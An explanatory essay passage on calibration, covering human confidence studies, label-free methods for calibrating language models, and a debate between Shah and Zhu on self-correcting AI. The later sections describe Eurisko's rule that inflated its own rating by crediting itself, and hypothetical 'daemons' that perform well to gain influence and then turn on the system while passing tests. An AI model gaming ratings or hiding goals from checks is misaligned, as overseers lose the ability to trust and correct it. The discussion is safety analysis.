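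This group was better calibrated with the AI predictions during a phase without outcome feedback, but only because the model's cautious probabilities happened to suit them. An equally accurate model with well-calibrated probabilities did not help them. Someone who never learned any outcomes could not tell which model's predictions to use.

Researchers disagree about how much people learn from outcomes alone. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites experiments by Baranski and Petrusic (1994) and by Martin and Mandel (2025) as evidence that outcome feedback doesn't improve calibration. Kelly and Mandel list several studies in which it did, and others in which it made people underconfident. Summaries of performance improve calibration more often, but not always. Kelly and Mandel cite a 2023 study by Doussau and colleagues as an exception.

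### When good reasoning looks like overconfidence

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that it is often a mistake to treat a gap between confidence and accuracy as a fault in the person, as most of these studies do. In one test described in his *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2021), 200 people compared American cities by population. They were 75% confident on average but got only 45% right. That is worse than random guessing, so the questions probably misled people whose general knowledge was sound.

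Dorst describes an urn of misprinted coins, 60 with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 100 times. Before the draw, a rational person gives each toss a 60% chance of landing heads. But the tosses will land all heads or all tails, so the person is certain to look badly miscalibrated. The reasoner who couldn't tell whether it was right 90% or 60% of the time was in the same position.

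A well-calibrated person can also look overconfident when a test happens to go badly. Suppose half the coins in a collection land heads 60% of the time and half land heads 90% of the time. Bianca can recognise each type, always guesses heads, and states the correct chance. She should be right about 75% of the time. If researchers pick out a set of tosses on which she was right only half the time, she will look overconfident on it, because she never says less than 60%. She has made no error of judgement, since the researchers chose those tosses by their outcomes, which she didn't know when she guessed.

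Dorst also gives the example of Calvin, who takes a geography test and is 80% confident in 50 of his answers, of which 70% are right. This result raises an observer's estimate of the chance that Calvin is substantially overconfident from 37.5% to 78%. But suppose the observer already knows that Calvin got only half of the whole test right, and therefore expects each of his answers to be 10 percentage points less likely to be true than a rational person in his position would have thought. Then the same result lowers the chance to 22%. The 10 points are Dorst's illustrative assumption, and the argument works only if a low score is weak evidence of how well Calvin reasons.

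Lichtenstein and Fischhoff separated easy questions from hard ones using population figures that participants didn't know, so even a perfectly rational person's confidence would change less than their accuracy from one group to the other. They noticed something similar and described the difference between the groups as a regression effect, which appears whenever two measures are imperfectly related.

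The defence works less well for the *Baba Is You* players. Unusually misleading levels could explain their first failures. But by the third prediction, each player knew that two similar assumptions had already failed on the same level, and was still about 70% confident in the next one.

Dorst advises using a calibration record to decide what to do next, not to judge how rational someone was. Anyone deciding whether to rely on Calvin needs to know how often the claims he is 80% confident in are true, whatever explains that rate.

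### Questions that never get an answer

Nobody can directly test whether people are calibrated on questions without answers, because scoring calibration requires the answers. The nearest substitute is to train people on one kind of question, test them on another without telling them the results, and score the test afterwards. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trained participants carried some of their calibration skill over to several tasks and none to two others.

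*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a study in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training that wasn't specific to football made them modestly less overconfident and more accurate. The researchers called the study exploratory. The students could also look up game results during the season, so feedback was available to them.

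People who have practised on their own report mixed results. Arnold became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't carry over well to predictions about things he cared about. *Takeaways from calibration training* reports 75% accuracy on 63 claims held with 80% confidence and 56% accuracy on 101 claims held with 60% confidence. The writer felt less well calibrated after switching to a new category of question, and needed some practice and feedback to adjust each time.

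People seem to carry over general caution from training more easily than knowledge of where they are reliable. The caution helps on new questions if they are as overconfident there as they were before training, but it makes their calibration worse if the new questions are easier for them. They can't tell which is the case without seeing the answers.

A forecasting tournament needs events that clearly happen or fail to happen within a reasonable time. If someone predicts that a line of research will produce useful results in 50 years, nobody can score the prediction until then. Arnold thinks researchers can develop good instincts within a field through trial and error, but he doubts that these instincts transfer well to fields they haven't mastered. He thinks people are guessing when they judge which research would prevent an AI catastrophe.

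He has more hope for researchers who have worked on several different kinds of problem and learned where their intuitions stop being useful. Such a researcher could record one prediction on entering each new field, before getting any feedback from it, and check it later. If 18 of 30 predictions came true, the record would support about 60% confidence in the next one, however certain the researcher felt. Justifying 99% confidence this way would require a nearly perfect record across hundreds of unrelated fields, more than anyone could enter in a lifetime.

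## Language models calibrated without labels

A language model can answer questions from hundreds of unrelated fields in an afternoon, so researchers can test its reliability in far more fields than any person could enter. It can also answer the same question many times with no memory of its earlier attempts, which a person can't do. Researchers have used this ability to try to calibrate models without labels, the correct answers that someone would otherwise have to supply for each question.

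### Reading a confidence and scoring it

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives each token it writes. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the geometric mean, which is about 0.71 here. Both figures depend on the wording as well as the answer. For example, a model that always names Paris as the capital of France could still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

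Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model, though it is unclear what the number measures. Or they can ask the same question repeatedly and use self-consistency, the share of answers that agree, as the confidence. If seven of ten answers are "Paris" in some form, the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much computing as asking once, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

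To score these figures, researchers need to know which answers were right. Suppose a model answers ten questions with the following results:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the error is 0.15. The Brier score, the average squared error used earlier for rain forecasts, is 0.225.

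A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

If the model had given 60% to all ten answers, as Ada did with her claims, its calibration error would have been 0, but its AUROC would have been 0.5 and its Brier score 0.24.

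### The percentages that models give

The confidence percentages that models state are often too high. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to give a number.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence correlated more closely with accuracy in models trained to reason at length. The correlation averaged 0.94 for five such models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the others. A high correlation doesn't imply calibration, since a model that is always 20 points too confident could still have a perfect one. The models' confidence also changed too little with the difficulty of the questions, as people's did in Lichtenstein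 and Fischhoff's experiments. The non-reasoning models' stated confidence was a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested more recent models on a quiz about charts and tables:

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 points |
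| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 points |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 points |

Four of the six models were underconfident on average. But the quiz was easy for all of them except Gemini, and a model that reports about 98% confidence in every answer will look calibrated on any quiz where it gets about 98% right. Each model's 102 answers also came from only 34 questions, each asked in three versions.

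Sánchez gave five of these models and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 a harder test, in which they had to find facts in a folder full of irrelevant documents. They got between 67.5% and 80.5% right. Sánchez reports that they were as confident when wrong as when right, which would mean their confidence had almost no resolution. He works for a company, had only 41 questions of this kind, and found that some of his conclusions depended on how he graded the answers.

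### Agreement as a stand-in for correctness

With labels, researchers can correct a model's percentages as Cleo could have corrected hers, by replacing each percentage with the share of answers given at that percentage that turned out right. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) do the same without labels by checking whether a second answer agrees with the first.

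An earlier version of their method, described in *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, first estimated the self-consistency of each answer by sampling, which can take many attempts per question. The newer version can work with two attempts. Checking whether two answers agree gives a poor estimate of self-consistency for one question, but averaging the results over many questions gives a good estimate of their average self-consistency.

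The simplest form of the method has three steps:

1. The model answers each of several hundred questions twice. The researchers record the token probability of the first answer and whether the second agrees with it.
2. They fit a curve that shows how often the answers agree at each level of token probability. The curve may rise or stay flat but never fall.
3. For a new question, the model answers once, and the curve converts the token probability into a confidence. If second answers agreed 70% of the time at that level, the confidence is 70%.

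A more elaborate version replaces the token probability with a score from a small predictor. The predictor takes the network's internal activations at the end of an answer and learns to estimate whether another attempt would give the same answer.

Zollo and colleagues tested this on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. All nine answered two sets of maths problems, and six also answered three sets of factual questions, which makes 36 combinations. They used 400 of the 1,000 questions in each set for calibration, without looking at the correct answers, and the other 600 for testing. The averages were:

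| Method | Labels used | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | No | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated percentage | No | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, corrected by agreement | No | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Learned predictor, two answers per training question | No | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Learned predictor, five answers per training question | No | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
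| Self-consistency over 100 samples | No | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Learned predictor trained on correct answers | Yes | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Correcting the token probabilities removed about two thirds of their calibration error but made them no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The learned predictor improved the separation a little. Sampling 100 answers to every new question improved it much more but took about 100 times as much computation.

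The predictor's average error was about 5 points on maths and about 12 points on factual questions. When the researchers calibrated it on one kind of question and tested it on another, the average error rose to 11 points, still lower than the 17.5 points of the raw token probabilities. The simpler correction was less reliable. When they calibrated it on one set of maths problems and used it on the other, the error was 14 points, higher than the 10 points without any correction.

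Zollo and colleagues also prove that, as the number of unlabelled questions grows, the reported confidence approaches the average self-consistency of the answers that receive it, however poor the starting score is. The bound on the difference between them shrinks slowly, roughly with the sixth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes more than 64 times as many. They acknowledge that the bound is loose at the sample sizes they used. It also covers only self-consistency, and the gap between confidence and truth can be as large as the gap between confidence and self-consistency plus the gap between self-consistency and truth. Nobody can measure that last gap without labels.

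### A weaker model as a reference

Companies usually train a language model in two stages, first to predict text and then to follow instructions and give good answers. The finished model is often more accurate than the base model from the first stage, but less well calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to correct the finished one.

In their example, two models predict whether each of many investments will double in value. The strong model gives half of them a 10% chance and the other half a 70% chance. The weak model, which is calibrated, gives all of them a 50% chance. The strong model's probabilities imply that 40% of the investments will double, but the weak model's imply 50%, so the two models can't both be calibrated.

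Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if both would be calibrated under some possible set of outcomes. They prove that a correction with a guaranteed benefit exists exactly when the models are not mutually calibrated. Their method makes the smallest change to the strong model's figures that would make the two models mutually calibrated. If the aim is to reduce squared error, the strong model's 10% and 70% become 20% and 80%.

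As long as half of all the investments double, this improves the strong model's Brier score by 0.01, whatever the true rates in the two groups. The theorem guarantees that the expected loss falls by at least the distance between the original figures and the corrected ones. How that distance is measured depends on the scoring rule. For the Brier score it is the average squared change, which here is 0.1² = 0.01.

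The new figures may still be far from calibrated. If half the investments in each group double, the right figure is 50% for both groups, and 20% and 80% are only slightly better than 10% and 70%. The correction can also make the figures worse if the weak model is wrong. If only 40% of all the investments double, as the strong model's original figures implied, the same change worsens the Brier score by 0.01.

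Kong and colleagues tested the method on three models with about eight billion parameters each, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared it with temperature scaling, a standard correction that uses labels.

| Model and questions | Calibration error before | Corrected without labels | Corrected with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.035 |
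| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 0.163 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.139 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.200 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 0.168 | 0.030 | 0.074 |

The label-free method reduced the error in every case. It did better than temperature scaling on all three CommonsenseQA tests and worse on all three MMLU-Redux tests, by a wide margin with Llama. The base model didn't always meet the theorem's assumption. The Ministral base model had an error of 0.139 on CommonsenseQA, but the correction still worked well.

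### Why base models are calibrated at all

The method depends on base models being calibrated, although nobody trains them to report confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its most likely answer on some class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict its training text better by lowering that probability whenever it is at 70%. Training rewards better predictions, so it should find an improvement this simple.

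They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and that the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text.

The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so for a hard maths problem, where a model often needs its written steps to reach an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected chain of thought to disrupt calibration. They also had no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers rather than accurate predictions of text.

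To test this, they ran more than 650 experiments on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. They took the most common answer as the model's prediction and that answer's share of the samples as the confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including the smallest ones. Many of the models with further training were overconfident.

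Base models that reasoned through maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer might appear in only 60% of the samples but be right almost every time. Self-consistency can therefore understate accuracy as well as overstate it.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found a way to predict whether a base model is calibrated without using correct answers. They added a small set of trainable parameters to each model and trained it to predict its own distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models that learned this easily were better calibrated. This is probably the nearest thing to a test of calibration without outcomes, but they tried it on only one family of models and one set of school maths problems. The method also assumes that the questions resemble the training text.

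### Nine wrong answers out of ten

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong answer nine times. Its self-consistency is 90%. This alone doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, because even a calibrated model gets one in ten of its answers at 90% wrong. It is miscalibrated if such mistakes are more common than that. The samples look the same either way, as in the two worlds where a method is right 90% or 60% of the time.

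The predictor of Zollo and colleagues would learn to assign this answer a confidence of about 90%, and more samples would only confirm that figure. In the rare cases where the model gave the right answer, the predictor would assign it about 10%. The guarantee would still hold, because these confidences would match how often the answers agree. Zollo and colleagues list such confident, consistent errors as a limitation of their method.

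A reference model can reveal the problem if it doesn't have the same problem itself. If the strong model gives 90% to each of 1,000 answers and a calibrated reference gives 60% to the same ones, the correction lowers them all to 60%. The correction makes the same change wherever the strong model gave the same figure, so it can't single out the answer with the shared mistake. If the base model used as the reference learned the mistake from the same text and gives it equally high confidence, the correction does nothing.

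The mistake might also come from the training text. If nine in ten web pages about a historical event repeat the same false claim, a base model that repeats it nine times out of ten is predicting that text well. Its confidence is calibrated to what people write, and so matches the truth only to the extent that the writers were right.

These methods are applied to unlabelled questions, but the models have already learned from outcomes during training. A base model learns by guessing the next token of a text, comparing the guess with the actual token and adjusting its parameters, and it does this billions or trillions of times. Many of those tokens are answers to questions. The model's calibration therefore draws on far more checked predictions than any weather forecaster has made, although nobody had to label the text for this purpose.

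Kong and colleagues needed correct answers to show that their reference models were better calibrated, and Zollo and colleagues needed them to show that agreement predicts correctness. Applying either method to a new kind of question without labels requires assuming that the relationship found on earlier questions still holds. For Zhu's spacecraft, nobody has a set of similar questions on which to check that assumption. Ten landing plans could agree because they all use the same wrong air pressure.

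### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers has more to base its confidence on. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how much a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering each of 270 questions. They cut off the reasoning when it reached a limit, and if the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

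Without any reasoning, the model got 41% of the questions right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose to 63% and the AUROC to 0.80. The AUROC eventually reached 0.88. On questions that only required recalling a fact, longer reasoning didn't make the answers more accurate, but the confidence still became more informative.

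Podolak and Verma think reasoning helps because it brings up alternatives. If a model first suggests Cambridge as Charles Babbage's birthplace and then considers London, its reasoning contains a reason for doubt. They gave the reasoning to a separate model that hadn't seen the final answer, and it produced much the same confidence. They concluded that the original model has no hidden measure of its own certainty and bases its stated confidence on what it has written. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports, in contrast, that pretrained models already contain a confidence signal that training can help them express.

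Repeated sampling is also effective at finding alternatives. Ten short answers, about 218 tokens in total, gave an AUROC of 0.88, while a single answer with a similar amount of reasoning gave 0.72. The reasoned answers were more accurate, though, at 55% compared with 37% for the short answers.

These results measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but the model remained badly calibrated. After 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, its confidence averaged about 95% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. Its average confidence across all answers was about 89%, but only 63% of them were right, so it was overconfident by about 26 points.

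Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, measured calibration error in four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. The models often gave more than 85% confidence to wrong answers. For two of the models, they also compared low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. The results were mixed, but on average both accuracy and calibration improved with more reasoning. Their abstract, however, says that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident.

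Calibration error fell where more reasoning led to more right answers, as on graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more, as the models became surer of their wrong answers. This doesn't have to conflict with Podolak and Verma's finding on factual questions, because confidence can rise on every answer and still be higher on the right ones.

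Part of a model's confidence may come from its phrasing. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that all the tested models were overconfident when they reasoned. Blocking certain phrases associated with overconfidence gave better calibration than letting the models reason normally.

### Models that check their own answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that language models struggled to correct their answers without external feedback and sometimes made them worse. Since then, companies have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in many steps, and these models often check a step or abandon an approach before they answer. They can do this without feedback on the current question, but they learned it from training that rewarded correct answers.

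Asking other models to imitate this behaviour has had mixed results. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) prompted models to think slowly and verify their work on maths problems. Qwen-3-8B's accuracy rose from 46% to 55%, and its calibration error fell from 0.196 to 0.134. The same prompting lowered the smaller Qwen-3-4B's accuracy from 41% to 28% and raised its calibration error from 0.093 to 0.275.

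Mei and colleagues gave models an easier task than correcting an answer. In a fresh session, a model read the reasoning behind an earlier answer and judged only how likely the answer was to be right. In one example, a model had dated Jasper Johns's commission of a work by Richard Serra to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When the model reread the reasoning, it identified the reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%.

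This kind of review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated. It worked better when the prompt told the model to look for flaws. Such a prompt may mostly lower confidence on all questions, as the analysts' training course did. That would explain why the harshest prompt reduced calibration error on SimpleQA, where the models were very overconfident, but slightly increased it on an easier set of questions.

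### Training with known answers

A common way to improve a model's reasoning is to let it attempt many problems, keep the solutions that reach the correct answer, and train it on those. Yeom and colleagues argue that this harms calibration because the model never learns what a wrong solution looks like. Their results are more mixed than this suggests. The calibration error of Qwen-3-4B nearly tripled, from 0.093 to 0.273, but that of Qwen-3-8B fell slightly, from 0.196 to 0.179, and three Llama models barely changed. Qwen-3-4B's AUROC also rose from 0.676 to 0.765, which means its confidence got better at separating correct answers from wrong ones even though its calibration got worse.

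Yeom and colleagues' alternative also uses the failed attempts. The model still learns to solve problems from the successful solutions, but it also learns from all the attempts to predict whether an attempt is correct. This brought the error down to 0.137 for the 4B model and 0.131 for the 8B model, but it made the smallest Qwen model's calibration worse.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, put confidence into the reward itself. If a model gains a point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer or for abstaining, it should always guess. They instead have the model state a confidence p with each answer, and reward it as follows:

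- right answer: 2p − p²
- wrong answer: −p²

If a model states confidence p in an answer that has a chance q of being right, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 by stating 60%, but only 0.27 by stating 90%. The reward also increases with q, so the model still gains by finding better answers.

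They had first tried telling the model how confident it had to be before answering, and changing the penalty for mistakes to match. But the model abstained about equally often whatever confidence level they set.

A model can learn from the reward only if it tries different levels of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that models start out using only a few values. A model that nearly always writes 95% will rarely discover that 60% would have earned a higher reward. The paper therefore trains the model to use a wide range of values before reinforcement learning begins, and reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* found that after training of this general kind, the model expressed low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong.

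Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on maths problems with known answers. They tested it and GPT-5 on harder maths problems, measuring how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when each model answered only if its confidence passed a threshold. Averaged over many thresholds, the logarithm of this ratio rose by 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio grew by factors of about 2.2 and 1.2.

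Wu and colleagues then tested the small model on SimpleQA without further training. Its calibration error was about the same as those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. They take this as evidence that knowing when to be uncertain is a skill that transfers between subjects. The comparison is less impressive because reasoning models tend to be poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, and a model that gets most questions wrong can achieve a low calibration error by giving low confidence to every answer.

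## Planning for correction instead of being right at once

People are often confident of reaching a goal without being confident of any particular plan. Suppose a captain sets out for a harbour 3,000 km away with a compass that is off by two degrees. If she holds her original course, she will miss the harbour by about 105 km. If she finds her position every 100 km and aims at the harbour again, she will miss by only about 3.5 km, the error of the last leg. She can therefore be nearly sure of arriving even though her original plan would almost certainly fail.

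She is confident in a process that revises the plan, but that process can also fail. If her instruments place the harbour 50 km too far north, every correction will steer her to the wrong spot. Correction also doesn't help if one leg of the trip runs onto a reef.

Zhu asked how anyone could build an AI system with a more than 99% chance of still pursuing its original goals after running for a billion years. He thought it would be easier to build a spacecraft that explored distant galaxies for that long, but he couldn't see how to do even that without a skilled zero-shot reasoner. Shah's main reply, in the comments on Zhu's post, was that people would get high confidence in such things by putting an AI in charge that keeps correcting course throughout that period.

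### The exchange between Shah and Zhu

The discussion began with an AI that improves itself. Shah thought Zhu was picturing a system that maximises a precisely defined goal, where a faulty change could turn the goal in a random direction. He thought a bad change to one part of a real system would probably make it perform worse without making it catastrophic. The AI could try the change on a copy of itself, test the copy on problems where it expected the change to help or harm, and drop the change if performance fell. Shah conceded that undoing a change afterwards would fail badly if the change drastically altered the AI's behaviour.

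His example was OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. A version with a serious bug still learned to beat human players. This supports his claim that bugs tend to be mild, but it casts doubt on his claim that the system would notice them. Anyone who judged the program by whether it beat people would have had no reason to look for a bug. Shah called the result "not encouraging for safety" in the same newsletter.

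Zhu replied that he worried about daemons more than random changes to the goal. Daemons are processes inside an AI that pursue their own ends and exploit flaws in the rest of the system. If he knew that an AI would reliably accept correction and never contain daemons, he would feel fairly good about letting it improve itself without formal zero-shot reasoning. Shah thought daemons needed separate research, and said they could arise even in Solomonoff induction, despite its strong mathematical guarantees. Zhu agreed that zero-shot reasoning wouldn't be enough by itself, but thought it might be critical against some kinds of daemon.

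When Shah brought up course correction, Zhu was surprised by how much they agreed. Zhu had pictured an AI that would act for a while, re-examine its plan, update it and act again, millions or billions of times, rather than one that would draw up a billion-year plan and leave it to run. He wanted zero-shot reasoning to ensure that no update introduced a critical error.

An AI that plans to correct its mistakes over time needs high confidence early on that its way of correcting itself will stay sound, but it doesn't have to foresee a billion years of events.

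Shah asked why the chance of a critical error should be so high without zero-shot reasoning. He allowed that even a one-in-a-million chance might be too high over a billion years, but suggested spending part of the first 10,000 years on the problem. He also expected the AI to correct the course of the task, with constant human input to keep its evaluations sound.

### Changing the part that does the correcting

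Another commenter asked whether Shah's approach would work for changes to how an AI makes or evaluates changes. The commenter's example was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980 to invent rules of thumb, including rules for inventing better rules. It sometimes broke itself, and Lenat had to notice and restart it.

The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes how Lenat would leave the program running in his office overnight and read the results in the morning, sometimes encouraging the most promising conjectures and weeding out mistakes. After he won a 1981 tournament of a space-battle game with a fleet that Eurisko had helped design, he gave himself about 60% of the credit and said neither he nor the program could have won alone.

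Lenat also reported that one of Eurisko's rules had reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors to every idea the program valued. A check on whether ratings were rising would have counted this as an improvement. Lenat eventually corrected the problem from outside the program, by protecting a small part of the code so that Eurisko couldn't change it.

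The commenter suspected that some apparently harmless bugs are pairs of errors that cancel out, as when a program moves away from its goal but the goal also has the wrong sign. Fixing only one of the two errors would be disastrous. Shah replied that the effect would be immediately obvious, so the AI would restore the old version or find the other error. That is plausible if the AI can still recognise the new behaviour as bad.

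The two traced their disagreement to whether a general reasoner would realise that it needs a theory of self-modification before it starts modifying itself. The commenter doubted that it would. An AI might believe that a change affects only its actions, and count on its future self to regret any harm and repair it, without seeing that the change would also remove the regret. Or it might judge each change worth the risk, even though a policy of accepting such risks leads to disaster. Zhu strongly agreed with this last point.

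Shah objected that they were imagining an AI much less sensible than a person. He thought he could improve a human being with high confidence if he understood his tool reasonably well and could test things first. The commenter would probably use a dial that raised intelligence, despite worrying about side effects such as a higher risk of brain cancer, but probably not a tool that rearranged individual cells. Shah answered that a sensible person would leave such a tool alone or study it first. But nobody has ever made millions of successive changes to their own mind, so nobody knows whether human good sense would be enough.

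Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* is closer to Shah's view. It considers an AI, A, that is deciding whether to create another AI, B. If A is as good at estimating as people are, it won't predictably overrate or underrate the value of B's existence, so it will weigh the decision correctly. The article then considers several further reasons for concern, including the argument that a long sequence of AIs requires great confidence in each change, and is mostly sceptical of them.

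Accurate estimates don't prevent the disaster the commenter described. Suppose A correctly judges that each change has a one-in-1,000 chance of ruining everything, and accepts each one because the benefit seems larger. After 5,000 changes, the chance of ruin is 99.3%.

### A million revisions

Shah's figure of one in a million sounds small, but its effect depends on the number of revisions. If each of a million revisions independently has that chance of a fatal error, the chance of getting through them all is:

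(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The process therefore fails about 63% of the time. If the AI or its overseers catch and undo 99% of the fatal errors in time, each revision has a one-in-100-million chance of disaster, and the process fails about 1% of the time.

| Share of fatal errors caught and undone | Failure within a million revisions | Failure within a billion revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost certain |
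| 99% | 1% | Almost certain |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Catching 99% of errors helps as much as making every revision a hundred times safer, which is a strong point in Shah's favour. But that isn't nearly enough over the billions of revisions Zhu mentioned.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduces a paper on self-modifying systems, suggests using mathematical reasoning for some changes, partly because it avoids a separate risk at each step. It considers statistical testing unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic, such as those to code that represents the system's goals. A proof is as strong as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, a long series of proofs adds very little risk.

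For example, suppose a set of axioms has a 99.9% chance of correctly describing the machine. If a million revisions all have valid proofs from those axioms, and the proofs cover everything that matters, there is still a 99.9% chance that every revision is sound. If each revision instead had its own independent 99.9% chance, the AI would be more likely than not to fail within the first 700.

The total risk also stays low if the risk per stage falls fast enough. If it is one in 100 at the first stage, one in 1,000 at the next, and keeps falling tenfold at each stage, the total stays at or below about 1.1% however many stages there are. This could happen if each improved AI were much better than the last at avoiding fatal errors, but neither Shah nor Zhu gave evidence that it would be.

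Shared causes can also make failure more likely. If there is a 10% chance that the checking method cannot detect any fatal errors, the chance of failure within a million revisions rises from 1% to about 7% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 63%).

The 1% figure also assumes that the checker works as well at the end as at the beginning. Suppose each revision has a separate one-in-a-million chance of disabling the checker without anyone noticing. The chance of failure within a million revisions then rises to about 27%. Zhu worries about this kind of damage to the correcting process. If people outside the system inspected the checker after every 1,000 revisions and repaired any damage, the chance would fall back to about 1%, which is roughly what Shah hoped human input would achieve.

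### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Noticing an error doesn't help if its effects are permanent. Suppose the checker catches every fatal error, but catches one in ten too late to reverse the damage. Even with a million revisions, the plan would still fail about 9.5% of the time.

On a flight to Mars, engineers can correct some errors but not others. Over the months of the journey, they can measure the craft's path and fire its engines to adjust it. The descent through the atmosphere takes only about seven minutes, while a radio signal takes between three and 22 minutes each way, so nobody on Earth can intervene. An onboard computer can still steer, but it can't replace a parachute that is too small. Zhu's engineer has no second spacecraft, so she has to size the parachute correctly before launch.

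Engineers also miss chances to correct a course. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program gave the effect of the thrusters in imperial units and another used metric. During the nine-month flight, navigators noticed that their figures were inconsistent. They discussed making an additional course correction but decided against it, and the craft flew far too low into the Martian atmosphere.

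Testing a change on a copy reveals a problem only if the test resembles the real case. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software from the Ariane 4, and engineers hadn't tested it on the new rocket's trajectory. A number grew too large for the space the program had allotted, the guidance computer shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The backup computer ran the same software and had just failed for the same reason.

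Daemons would be especially hard to catch this way. Shah described a daemon as doing its task well to gain influence and only later turning against the system, so a copy containing one could pass every performance test. Shah's approach of testing and undoing is therefore weakest against the danger that most concerned Zhu, although Zhu hadn't shown how zero-shot reasoning would remove that danger either.

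### How much time there would be

Even realistic tests take time. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, engineers need about three million independent tests without a failure. If each test takes an hour, running them one after another would take about 340 years. That fits easily into Shah's 10,000 years, and running copies in parallel would be much faster. But the tests might not fit if the AI makes all its revisions within hours.

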